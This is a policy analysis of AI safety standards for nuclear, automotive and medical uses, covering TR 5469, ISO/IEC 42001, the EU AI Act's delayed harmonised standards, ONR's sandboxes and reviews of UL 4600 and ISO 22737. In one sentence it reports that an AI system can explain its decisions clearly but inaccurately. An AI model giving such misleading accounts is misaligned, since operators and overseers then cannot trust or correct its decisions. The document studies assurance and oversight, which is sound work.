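Adelard's overview of AI standards for the nuclear regulator includes TR 5469 and another cross-industry standard, ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality. A company that follows it has an AI policy, defines responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Outside auditors can certify that the company does this.

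The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the company, so it would not change if the company moved the alarm filter from level C to level A1. An auditor would check that somebody had assessed the risk of the move. But the standard sets no failure rate for the filter to meet and no tests for it to pass, so two certified companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same filter.

The word "risk" adds to the confusion, so TR 5469 defines it twice. In management, it means the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. In functional safety, it means the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company can manage the first kind of risk competently and still sell a product with too much of the second. ISO/IEC 42001 may still help, because a company that keeps no records of its training data will struggle to write a safety case. A certificate is therefore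 useful but weak evidence about the product.

### Missing numbers

IEC 61508 already sets numerical targets for a whole safety function. A function that acts rarely, for example, must fail on fewer than one in 100 demands to reach SIL 2. But the developer of the alarm filter cannot find out how much of that allowance the network's mistakes may use, or what test result would show that the network stays within its share.

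TR 5469 offers a procedure for setting acceptance criteria rather than a fixed error rate. The developer identifies desirable properties, selects methods to achieve them, derives acceptance criteria from the methods, and argues that the criteria fit a general principle of tolerable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. A committee could set rules for deriving the error rate, such as a minimum confidence level for each SIL, even though no single rate would suit both alarm filters and warehouse robots. TR 5469 mentions 95 per cent confidence only as an example.

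The amount of data is a related gap. According to the report, the size of a test set should follow from the target failure rate and the confidence required, and for a simple case a developer can do the calculation. If the filter handles n independent emergencies without a miss, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 100 when

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n = 299. A plant with five emergencies a year would take about 60 years to supply them, and by then it would be a different plant.

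This formula covers only testing, and the report's criteria for training data are qualitative. The data should include every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis, cover all reasonable variations of each, and be large and diverse enough. An annex is more specific and describes three grades of requirement. For the middle grade, the data should in principle cover every pair of relevant conditions, such as each type of alarm during both start-up and normal running. Ten conditions that can each take three values have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than twenty well-chosen cases can include every pair. The annex does not specify how many examples each pair needs or link the three grades to SILs. If developers cannot collect enough training data for some case, the annex allows them to loosen the coverage standard if they record what they check by other means.

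### Strange inputs and tired operators

A model may behave unpredictably when an input is unlike its training data. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a golf cart that used a neural network to detect cars and people. In a laboratory, they put a panel in front of it with the back of a car printed on a white background. The network often classified the panel as a bed, which had not happened in their computer simulation. They considered deleting "bed" from the possible answers, but that would not prevent other unexpected errors.

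A developer would want a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs and switches to a safe backup. TR 5469 surveys many ways to build one and describes their weaknesses. Simple limits on each input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and a network's own confidence is a poor guide because classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. The report advises developers to consider how well different monitors perform, but it sets no minimum detection rate or maximum rate of false alarms. Both matter, because a monitor that rejects every unusual input would switch off the alarm filter during emergencies, when operators most need it. If the monitor also uses ML, it needs its own assurance.

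Human supervision is the other common safeguard, but TR 5469 acknowledges that a supervisor sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add to it. In its example, an automated car drives slowly on black ice, and the driver, who cannot see the ice, takes over because the car seems too cautious.

That driver overrules a correct decision, but it can be equally hard to catch a wrong decision that looks sensible. Adelard expects that operators may have to diagnose an AI's faults as they emerge. This would be difficult with the alarm filter, because its dangerous error is to hide an alarm, which leaves operators with nothing on the screen to question. Explanations may not help either, since TR 5469 notes that an AI system can explain its decision clearly and coherently but inaccurately.

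The developer therefore needs to know what the operators must be able to see, how long they need to react, and how many of the filter's errors the safety case may assume they will catch. TR 5469 suggests tools such as a simulator that shows the likely result of each decision, but it does not answer these questions. The new IEC 61508 seems unlikely to answer them either, because IEC says the related requirements in Part 1 cover only the hazard and risk analysis, with references to outside guidance for the rest.

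### Retrained and borrowed models

The company might retrain the filter after installing a new pump. TR 5469 recommends planning for such changes during development, including a protocol for changing the model. The developer should analyse the impact of a change, verify the affected parts again, and revalidate the complete system if the analysis shows this is needed.

But retraining can change a network's behaviour in any situation, as with the pedestrian detector. The developer still cannot find out from the general standards when retraining requires a new independent assessment, or whether a model may be approved if it is better on average but worse at one rare emergency. Medical device regulators have begun to handle this with change control plans agreed in advance.

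IEC has added requirements on regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to see whether a change has broken anything. That should help, but Bloomfield and colleagues could not repeat the golf cart tests exactly because the simulator's timing varied from run to run. A different result after retraining might have come from the simulator rather than the new model.

Models that keep learning in service are even harder. Adelard points out that the developer would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which it considers infeasible in most cases. The general documents do at least give usable guidance on this point, because TR 5469 restricts such learning to level D.

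The last gap concerns general-purpose models, such as large language models, because most of the advice in TR 5469 assumes that the developer controls the training. Adelard lists summaries of plant data for operators among the possible nuclear applications, and the company might replace its filter with one of these models to summarise the alarms in plain English. It would not know what training data the supplier had used, so it could not compare the data with its own hazard analysis, and the supplier might replace the model at any time.

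The report mentions publicly available pre-trained models mainly as a security problem, since attacks that work on one model often work on others. It has no guidance on what a supplier should disclose, or on how to divide responsibility between the supplier and the company. On the most cautious reading, a general-purpose model belongs in Class III, so the company can use it only at level D.

Language models can also write code during development, and Adelard expects commercial products to contain more and more of it. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI used as a development tool, and if reviewers can read and test the code, existing methods do much of what is needed. IEC is also adding requirements for software support tools. The problems with this use therefore seem much closer to being solved than those of putting the model itself in the control room.

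### Simulation as evidence

The golf cart belonged to TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on the assurance of autonomous vehicles. In 2020 Bloomfield and colleagues recommended that developers justify the role of each kind of simulation and establish how far they can trust the results, but left open how to combine simulation with other evidence to give enough confidence in a vehicle. TR 5469 covers both recommendations in detail and advises developers to check simulators against physical tests. On the open question, it tells developers to consider how much simulation is sufficient, but not how to decide. TS 22440 could go further because it can set requirements, but its published scope lists much the same topics and does not mention numerical thresholds.

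## What happens when a law depends on standards that are not ready?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. When the standards were late, legislators postponed the requirements. By contrast, if ISO publishes TS 22440 late, engineers have to manage without it, but nobody's legal duties change.

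### From the Act to a presumption of conformity

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their wording is deliberately open. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) cite the requirements that data have "appropriate statistical properties" and that people be able to oversee the system effectively. A manufacturer cannot test a product against phrases like these, so the European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write more precise standards.

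The Commission's standardisation request can settle technical points, such as what accuracy means. If one scan in a hundred shows a cancer, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99 per cent accurate, yet it misses every cancer. The request therefore defines accuracy as the ability to perform the intended task. In *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, Shrishak (2023) welcomed this clarification as a step in the right direction.

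Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC run together, drafts the standards, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each published text against the Act. If the text reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, which makes it a "harmonised standard". Authorities then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that this presumption shifts the burden of evidence but does not remove the duty to comply.

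Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer may offer other evidence of compliance. For some products, though, the standards also determine who may assess compliance. Toy safety law, for example, allows manufacturers that have applied harmonised standards to assess their own products. If the toy contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if harmonised standards, or an official substitute, also cover all the AI requirements. Otherwise it has to pay an outside assessor (a notified body).

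In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public must have free access to them. ISO and IEC, which sell their standards, sued the Commission that December to protect their copyright. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) warns that Europe could lose the international bodies' contributions, depending on the outcome of the case.

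### Which products the Act reaches

The Act applies directly to some products, but for others it only obliges the EU to add similar requirements to the law for that industry. The table follows the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act.

| Product | How the AI Act's requirements reach it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Directly, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
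| Machinery, such as a warehouse robot | Through machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | Through vehicle approval law | When the Commission adopts the vehicle rules |
| Aircraft | Through aviation law, whose new AI rules must take the Act's requirements into account | When the Commission adopts the aviation rules |

The Act therefore does not apply directly to the car with the pedestrian detector. Kilian and colleagues suggest that a later version of ISO/PAS 8800 could carry its requirements into vehicle approval. Machinery was in the group of products the Act applies to directly until the Omnibus moved it. Manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own AI standards.

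In the direct group, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that needs outside assessment, or a safety component of one. A component can qualify because its purpose is to reduce a danger or because its failure would create one. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports the Commission's example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The provider may describe the software as an energy saver, but its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion. Annex III of the Act separately lists high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, recruitment and education.

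### The missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023 with a deadline of 30 April 2025, about 23 months later. Kilian and colleagues cite a median of 28.5 months from request to completion, so a committee working at the usual speed would have missed the deadline. JTC 21 also had to produce about 35 documents, many of which depended on each other. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the Commission extended the deadline to August 2025 and that JTC 21 missed that date too.

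CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a measure that the two organisations announced in October 2025 and called exceptional and temporary. A draft normally goes to the national bodies twice, for an enquiry and then for a formal vote. Under the measure, a draft that did well at the enquiry could skip the vote, and JTC 21 would address the comments in the next version.

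The first standard finished was EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for companies that provide AI. Its catalogue record lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so it does not seem to have taken the shortcut. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October.

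The other standards are further behind. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry in May 2026, and a cybersecurity draft was circulating by July. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. But the published documents include technical reports, and the European Parliament's timeline lists EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard so far.

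In late 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, citing the lack of standards and delays in appointing national authorities. The Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. It moved the date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

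In December 2026, much of the Act applies, including its bans on certain practices, but the duties for high-risk systems do not. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Articles 9 to 15 still have no harmonised standards, so a company that wanted to comply early would have to work out for itself what counts as "appropriate" data.

The new dates may also be tight. EN 18286 took roughly a year from enquiry to citation. At that pace, the risk management standard would be cited around May 2027, about 15 months before the duties begin for medical devices but only seven months before they begin for Annex III uses. Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI applications and concluded that providers need at least 12 months to implement such standards.

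### Are the deadlines to blame for vague standards?

One argument against firm deadlines is that a committee short of time will write down whatever its members already agree on. It is much easier to agree that a company should have a testing procedure than to agree on the test. The October 2025 measure gives this argument some support, because it would have allowed a standard to take legal effect before anyone had answered the objections to it.

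EN 18286 is a process standard, but this is weak evidence for the argument because Article 17 requires a process. The standards on accuracy and robustness will be a better test.

AI standards were also vague before the deadlines came close. In March 2024, more than a year before the first deadline, Pouget and Zuhdi described a study in which the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, assessed eight promising AI standards. The JRC rated all eight middling or poor for maturity and level of detail, and expected compliance with almost all of them to be hard to check. Pouget and Zuhdi attribute this to researchers still developing rigorous ways to verify machine learning, which is why many AI standards concentrate on governance, transparency and human control.

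The breadth of the standards is probably another cause. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the Act, reports that the JRC wants a small number of requirements that apply across all sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. The JRC also wants the standards to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Doing both is hard because no single error rate would suit both a recruitment tool and a heart monitor. More time would help researchers develop better tests but would not solve this problem.

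The JRC's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that the international standards under consideration only partly covered the Act's requirements, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the gaps. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues wrote that the new standards should be about AI systems and products. This would rule out relying on ISO/IEC 42001 alone, since its certificates apply to companies. International standards also fell short on protecting fundamental rights.

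These assessments concern the standards JTC 21 started from and the ones it should write. The Commission formally reviews a standard only after it is published, and so far only EN 18286 has passed that review.

### The cost of waiting

When the Commission proposed the delay, Executive Vice President Henna Virkkunen said it was not backing down and wanted the supporting tools in place before the rules applied. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also mentions reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied for easier rules.

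The case against delay is that it leaves people without the Act's protections, in some cases long after the duties begin. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before that date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. For example, a company could launch a diagnostic device in July 2028 and sell it unchanged for years. This gives the company a reason to avoid redesigning the device, even where a redesign would make it safer. How long the exemption lasts will also depend on whether retraining a network counts as a significant change.

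For safety-critical products, other laws limit the damage from a delay. The diagnostic device still has to satisfy medical device law, and a car still needs approval. The delay postpones the additional scrutiny of problems specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness. Pouget and Zuhdi note that European assessors had approved many AI medical devices without any AI standards, most of them narrow systems trained on well-defined data. The delay is likely to do more harm with recruitment software, which has no comparable approval system.

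Delay could also reward slow drafting. Kilian and colleagues found that large companies dominate the standards committees, and that major American technology and consulting firms often make up most of the participants. Some of these companies will have to comply with the finished rules. A complaint to the European Ombudsman is about the transparency of the process and the range of experts in JTC 21. None of this shows that anyone has drafted slowly on purpose, and the short original timetable is enough to explain most of the delay.

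The incentive was stronger in the Commission's original proposal, under which finishing the standards quickly could have brought the duties forward. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that the Commission could have decided early that adequate standards or other tools existed. The duties would then have applied six months later for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The final law has fixed dates, so finishing the standards early cannot bring the protections forward, and committee members gain nothing from delay unless legislators postpone the duties again, as they have already done once.

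### Common specifications

As a fallback for late standards, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity. It can do this if, among other things, the standards bodies have missed their deadline. According to Kilian and colleagues, it cannot do so if a harmonised standard is likely to appear before the specifications could be adopted. JTC 21 missed its deadline in August 2025, but the Omnibus lists common specifications among the tools that were also late.

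The Commission has written precise specifications before. One that Pouget and Zuhdi describe, for tests that diagnose infections such as HIV, leaves little to interpretation. It sets out how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, what to measure and what score the test must reach.

Such specifications would suit requirements that experts know how to write but have failed to agree on. They might also suit decisions that engineers feel they lack the authority to make. Pouget and Zuhdi recommend them for assessing risks to fundamental rights, because CEN and CENELEC are reluctant to set thresholds there. They would be less useful for a pedestrian detector, because the Commission's officials would lack the same knowledge that the committee lacks.

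### When experts cannot agree on any method

Suppose JTC 21 cannot agree on any way to show that a certain kind of network is robust enough for a medical device. If the standard leaves the matter out, the presumption of conformity does not cover it. The manufacturer can still present its own evidence to a notified body, which must then judge the network's robustness without an agreed method. If the notified body is not convinced, the manufacturer cannot sell the device in the EU. This may be the right result for a technology that nobody knows how to check, and TR 5469 treats Class III components in a similar way.

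The committee might instead settle on a clause vague enough for everyone to accept, such as a duty to test robustness "as appropriate". If the Commission cited the standard, this would be worse for patients than having no clause on robustness, because a manufacturer with weak evidence would gain the presumption of conformity and the authorities would have to prove that the device was not robust.

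The Commission can prevent this by refusing to cite the standard, although that will be harder as August 2028 approaches and manufacturers have nothing else to follow. According to its revised request, the presumption can attach to parts of a standard, so the Commission could cite only the clauses that are precise and leave the others to the notified bodies.

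## How can a regulator judge whether a new AI standard is adequate?

The European Commission decides whether to cite a standard in the Official Journal, and other regulators must similarly decide how much weight to give a standard. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has published a plan for this. Adelard wrote the first version in ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) and updated it in its own *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (March 2026). Both documents are advice to ONR, not its policy.

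The quality of standards matters particularly to ONR because of how its inspectors judge computer-based safety systems. They assess "production excellence", which is how well the developer built the system, and "independent confidence building measures", which are checks by somebody else. Standards largely define production excellence, so if a standard is weak, ONR learns little from a developer's compliance with it and has to rely mostly on the independent checks. This is a problem for machine learning, because the methods for checking it are unsettled.

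In 2021 Adelard expected many of the AI standards then in development to be derivative or of low quality because committees were writing so many at once. By March 2026 it had seen some progress but still found AI standards "not mature enough" to be a solid foundation for assessing deployed systems.

### Three phases

Adelard's route map has three overlapping phases, with separate tasks for standards in each.

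In the first phase, over one to two years, ONR and the industry would close gaps in standards, discourage premature ones, and decide how to validate a standard. Validation has to be planned this early because a before-and-after comparison needs records from before companies adopted the standard, and nobody can collect those later.

ONR could most directly discourage a premature standard by declining to treat it as relevant good practice. It can also try to improve the standard during drafting. Adelard recommended in 2021 that ONR work with groups at the IEC and the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to get them to record the reasons for their requirements.

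The second phase runs for up to five years. ONR would assess how useful the emerging standards are, evaluate experience from other sectors, and build agreement on how to interpret the documents. In the third phase, three to ten years out, it would validate the standards and assess their impact. Work would also begin on standards for general-purpose AI platforms.

These dates are not a reliable forecast. The 2021 version had the same three phases with the same lengths, and nearly five years later Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still early in the first. Adelard expects the pace to depend on how much the industry wants to use AI and how quickly research advances.

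### What ONR would use in the meantime

Adelard advises ONR to concentrate on developing relevant good practice until standards mature. Published standards are normally a source of good practice, so for now it would have to come from elsewhere. After a pilot project in 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency concluded that guidance should start as principles and case studies.

Principles such as "human oversight" are too broad for an inspector to check. Adelard proposes turning each one into a claim and dividing the claim into smaller ones until it is clear what evidence would support them. For the chemical plant's alarm filter, one smaller claim might be that operators will notice when the filter hides an important alarm. The company could test this in a control-room simulator. Adelard warns that principles can conflict, and that a system can satisfy all of them and still be unsafe.

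Adelard also wants companies to start with simple, less critical uses. It rates the risk of a proposed use by how badly a failure would affect the plant's safety functions and whether anyone would notice it. A failure with a minor effect is low risk if ordinary monitors would catch it and medium risk if the output would be wrong but plausible. If the effect would be significant, these ratings rise to medium and high. Adelard leaves out how often failures happen because it thinks this may be too hard to estimate for ML.

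This is a sensible way to begin, but informal good practice can be premature too. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) acknowledges that good practice for nuclear AI is still emerging and has not yet been validated by extensive use. ONR can revise its guidance faster than a committee can revise a standard, but until it does, the guidance binds companies much as a standard would.

### Five questions for a reviewer

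Adelard's criticisms and recommendations suggest five questions to ask about any new standard:

- **Does the scope include the ML component?** A standard can apply to a product that contains ML and still exclude the ML.
- **Are the tests rigorous enough for the claim?** The answer depends on what the company wants to conclude from a pass.
- **Does the standard cover the whole life cycle?** This includes collecting the data, training the model and changing it after deployment, as well as the new ways in which data and models can fail or come under attack.
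- **Did the committee record its reasoning?** If it did not, a later reader cannot tell whether the reason for a clause still holds, as happened with the "NR" in IEC 61508-3.
- **Who has used the standard, and with what result?** Companies in another industry may have years of experience with it.

The questions are ordered roughly by how much work they take to answer. A reviewer can usually answer the first by reading a few pages, while the last may require years of data and a method for separating the standard's effect from other factors.

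A regulator can save a lot of work by first asking simple questions, such as whether a standard addresses functional safety and whether it distinguishes between levels of criticality. In 2021 Adelard reviewed six documents in detail. It thought IEEE 7010 less relevant to functional safety because that standard covers the effect of autonomous systems on human well-being. Guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group, deals directly with neural networks, including their data, test coverage and the records that investigators need after an incident. But the version Adelard reviewed did not distinguish between levels of criticality, so a reviewer could not use it to decide how much more evidence a shutdown system needs than a warning display.

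### How many tests are enough?

ONR's 2026 report describes a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before anyone applies for permission. One proposal was a neural network that would sort radiographs of welds into those it cleared and those it flagged as showing unacceptable defects. A human radiographer would review those it flagged but only periodically check those it cleared.

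The target is the industry's current standard of detecting 90 per cent of the defects that matter, with 95 per cent confidence. By the same calculation as for the alarm filter, the network would have to find the defects in 29 independent welds without a miss, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. A test of that size is manageable and, unlike most AI standards, this one links the size of the test to the claim being tested.

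A reviewer would still have questions about the test. Good manufacturing makes defects rare, so the developers may need synthetic images or images from other applications, and 29 of those would be weaker evidence than 29 real defects. The developers also train and test the network only on images with defects, so the test cannot show how often the network would reject a sound weld. The average could also hide a rare kind of defect that the network always misses.

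Whether 90 per cent is good enough depends on what else would prevent or contain a leak if the network cleared a bad weld, because a radiographer might not look at that film for a long time, or ever.

### ISO 22737: five tests for a driverless shuttle

ISO 22737 is a standard for low-speed automated driving, such as a shuttle on a set route. Adelard called it an "egregious example" of standards that may not address the main problems of ML. It excludes sensors based on ML and requires only about five tests. Adelard considered this incompatible with the rigour expected of safety-critical systems, especially in the nuclear industry.

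The weld calculation shows how little five tests can establish. If a shuttle passes five independent tests, its operator can be 95 per cent confident only that it would fail fewer than about 45 per cent of similar tests, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The comparison is rough because the tests in a standard are chosen scenarios, not random samples of traffic, and a well-chosen scenario may reveal more than a random one. But five scenarios could not cover the variety of people who might step in front of a shuttle.

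The exclusion of ML sensors is easier to defend, because if the committee did not know how to assess them, leaving them out was better than adding a vague clause. But a city might treat compliance as evidence about the whole shuttle, including a neural network that detects pedestrians. An authority could reasonably use the five tests as a minimum check, as long as it asked for separate evidence about the sensors.

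ISO published the first edition in July 2021, the month after Adelard finished its study, so Adelard was criticising an earlier draft. A regulator considering the standard now would need to check whether the criticism still applies to the current text.

### A mixed verdict on UL 4600

Adelard had a better opinion of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other products, which lists the topics that a developer's safety case must address. The standard explicitly covers ML and the whole life cycle, including changes to a model after deployment. Adelard also liked its focus on outcomes.

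Adelard singled out the standard's list of "pitfalls", or common mistakes. One is that altering a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, is prone to invalidating the safety case. A reviewer can check whether the developer's safety case addresses a pitfall and object if it doesn't. The list should be useful even to a regulator who never adopts the standard.

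Adelard criticised UL 4600 for repeating much of the existing safety standards and for referring back to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 for development methods. A developer who follows those references will again have difficulty with specifications and code coverage. UL 4600 also excludes performance criteria, so the developer of a pedestrian detector, for example, has to propose and defend an acceptable miss rate. Some of its examples would need rewriting for a nuclear site, where a robot's operating conditions are unlike those on a road.

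Adelard described part of this as an initial observation and planned to investigate further whether the standard could help define production excellence. In the meantime, it thought the objectives and clauses might help people review safety cases, and it suggested that ONR watch how the car industry used the standard. UL has since published new editions in 2022 and 2023, so a regulator should not rely on the 2021 review alone.

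In 2026, Adelard reached a similar view of the newer ISO/PAS 8800. It does not apply directly to nuclear plants, but Adelard found its principles useful for safety-related AI.

### Accepting part of a standard

These verdicts are easier to act on if a regulator can accept part of a standard. The regulator lists the clauses it accepts as a means of compliance, attaches conditions or changes to others, and leaves out the rest. The FAA's notice of November 2026 on ASTM F3264-25, a specification for certifying small aeroplanes, is an example from outside AI. The US Food and Drug Administration can also recognise only part of a standard for medical devices.

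A regulator might accept UL 4600's list of pitfalls as the minimum that a safety case must address, and then set its own performance criteria. It might accept ISO 22737's tests for the vehicle's basic behaviour, but state that they are not evidence about ML sensors.

It also helps if the regulator accepts a specific edition of a standard, such as F3264-25, where "25" stands for 2025. Then, if the committee later weakens a clause, the new wording does not count until the regulator has reviewed it. This matters more for AI standards than for most, since committees are likely to revise them often.

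Clauses in a standard often depend on each other, so a regulator that accepts a test but not the clause on choosing test data may end up with a test that is easy to pass. Partial acceptance also means that companies have to track which clauses apply, and these may differ from country to country. If regulators accept very different parts, a manufacturer loses much of the benefit of having an international standard.

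### What other nuclear regulators have found

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ONR and Canada's nuclear regulator published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They thought the industry was unlikely to agree on AI-specific standards soon, and advised companies to start from existing nuclear standards.

Their example is an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions in the control room. No standard covers this specifically, but there are standards on control rooms, safety software and classifying systems by importance. The company would identify the requirements in these standards that do not work for AI. For each gap, it would find another way to manage the risk, such as a conventional backup to which the existing standards fully apply. In effect, the company reviews the standards for one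 product, and the regulator checks the review.

The three regulators also noted that no method existed for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. Confidence may therefore have to come from the equipment around the component. They advised using the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean not using AI.

The NRC also issued a study of gaps in its own regulatory framework in October 2024, which Nuclear Engineering International attributes to the Southwest Research Institute. Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, summarised the result in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), calling the current regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence". Adelard had reached much the same conclusion about Britain in ONR's 2021 study. It found ONR's safety principles strong but thought the guidance beneath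 them needed more interpretation for AI.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a rule that tells companies to control risks adequately can apply to almost any new technology. It leaves the details to guidance and standards, and those details are hard to settle for ML. The NRC seems to recognise the difference, since *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* makes the applicability of standards a separate task from that of the regulations. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) also lists new guidance and procedures among the possible remedies for gaps.

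### What the sandboxes added

ONR's 2026 sandbox covered the weld radiographs and several ways of characterising nuclear waste. The participants drafted parts of mock safety cases around three claims: that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will keep meeting them. They found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with British regulation. ONR stresses that this finding is not a formal regulatory position, and that the safety of each use depends on how companies design and implement it.

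ONR concluded that goal-setting rules can accommodate a new technology better than prescriptive ones, which have to wait for standards and guidance to mature. But it also expects that each application will probably need its own framework of evidence in the near term. A good standard would save the work of defining one each time. The sandbox used a University of York method for building ML safety cases, which gave the discussions some structure, but the companies still had to work out what evidence their own systems needed.

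ONR proposes that companies begin with strict controls and relax them as they learn how often the AI is wrong. In one of the waste projects, a network picks out items that people now identify by eye. It detects about 80 per cent of them, whereas the existing process of human inspection and radiation checks sends no waste to the wrong place. A separate gamma detector would check the items the network picks. If the operators counted the network's errors while these controls were in place, they could produce the kind of record of results a standards committee needs.

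OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* covers an international sandbox run through the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, and lists standards for verifying and validating AI among the priorities for future guidance. American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* adds that the participants did not think explainability alone was sufficient for uses with higher safety consequences. A standard that required explanations from an AI system but no other evidence would therefore do badly on the question about tests.

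### Do regulators have the staff?

All of these reviews need people who understand both machine learning and the plant or vehicle in question, and few people do. Adelard lists the scarcity of experts and resources as a possible obstacle to its route map. Participants in the OECD project wanted more overlap between nuclear and AI expertise, and ONR says regulators need this combination as much as companies do.

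The sandbox took seven months and more than 20 people from ten organisations to cover only two types of use. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*, it depended on £261,028 that ONR won in a government competition. ONR admits that such funding may not arrive when the industry needs it. One alternative it is considering is for the industry to pay, but regulators would then have to convince the public that their judgement was still independent.

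ONR is training inspectors and writing a handbook for future sandboxes, and the NRC has planned to hire AI specialists and retrain existing staff. These measures will take time, and the regulators have to compete with AI companies for the same people.

The shortage is a good reason not to expect every regulator to review every AI standard in depth, but a weaker reason not to review them at all. If nobody reviews a standard, inspectors have to judge its adequacy each time a company relies on it. One review can serve many applications, and a consultancy can carry it out, as Adelard did for ONR.

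Regulators could also share reviews. The three nuclear regulators have agreed to exchange lessons on AI, though acceptance by one does not bind the others. Their laws differ, and they may make different decisions about the same standard. Regulators could still use each other's reviews of the evidence, because whether five tests are enough to support a claim about a shuttle, for example, does not depend on the country.

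Committees could also do some of the work. Checking a written argument for a clause is much quicker than reconstructing the argument from the clause. A regulator with few experts could therefore ask the committee for its reasons, the evidence behind them and any results from use, and review standards that arrive without this material last.

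## How could anyone show that a safety standard works?

A committee can record its reasons for a clause before anyone has results from using it, and reasons that seem good sometimes turn out to be wrong. Graydon and Holloway therefore describe relying on an untested standard as an experiment, in which developers build software to the standard and find out later whether the systems containing that software are safe. The experiment is unlikely to show whether the standard works unless someone plans what data to collect. In May 2014, Graydon and Holloway held a workshop in Newcastle upon Tyne on how to plan such experiments.

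An industry's good safety record is not enough to show that its safety standard works. Careful companies may both follow the standard and build safe products, and the safety may come mostly from their care. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would go on building safe software without their standards. Assessors also vary in strictness, and companies may have used several versions of a standard over the years. Aviation, for example, has an excellent record, but the record alone does not show how much of it is due to DO-178C and its predecessors.

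### What "works" could mean

Before researchers can test a standard, they need to know what it should achieve. Few standards state this in a way that anyone could test. ISO 26262, for example, offers guidance to "help avoid" risk, and it is hard to imagine a result that would contradict this. Graydon and Holloway discuss four possible meanings of "works".

In the most demanding sense, a standard works if following it reduces the uncertainty in a claim and puts a limit on what remains. For example, a regulator might want to conclude that cars with a compliant pedestrian detector hit fewer than a certain number of people per million miles. This sense matters most for deciding whether to allow a car on the road, but Graydon and Holloway think too little is known to say whether any current standard meets it.

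A standard might also work by making particular mistakes rarer, which researchers can check more easily. The clause on representative training data would work in this way if fewer detectors reached the road without having been trained on examples of skateboarders. But the list of mistakes comes from past systems, and new technology brings new ones. A rule against most backward jumps in a program may have prevented errors in assembly language, but it makes no sense in most modern languages.

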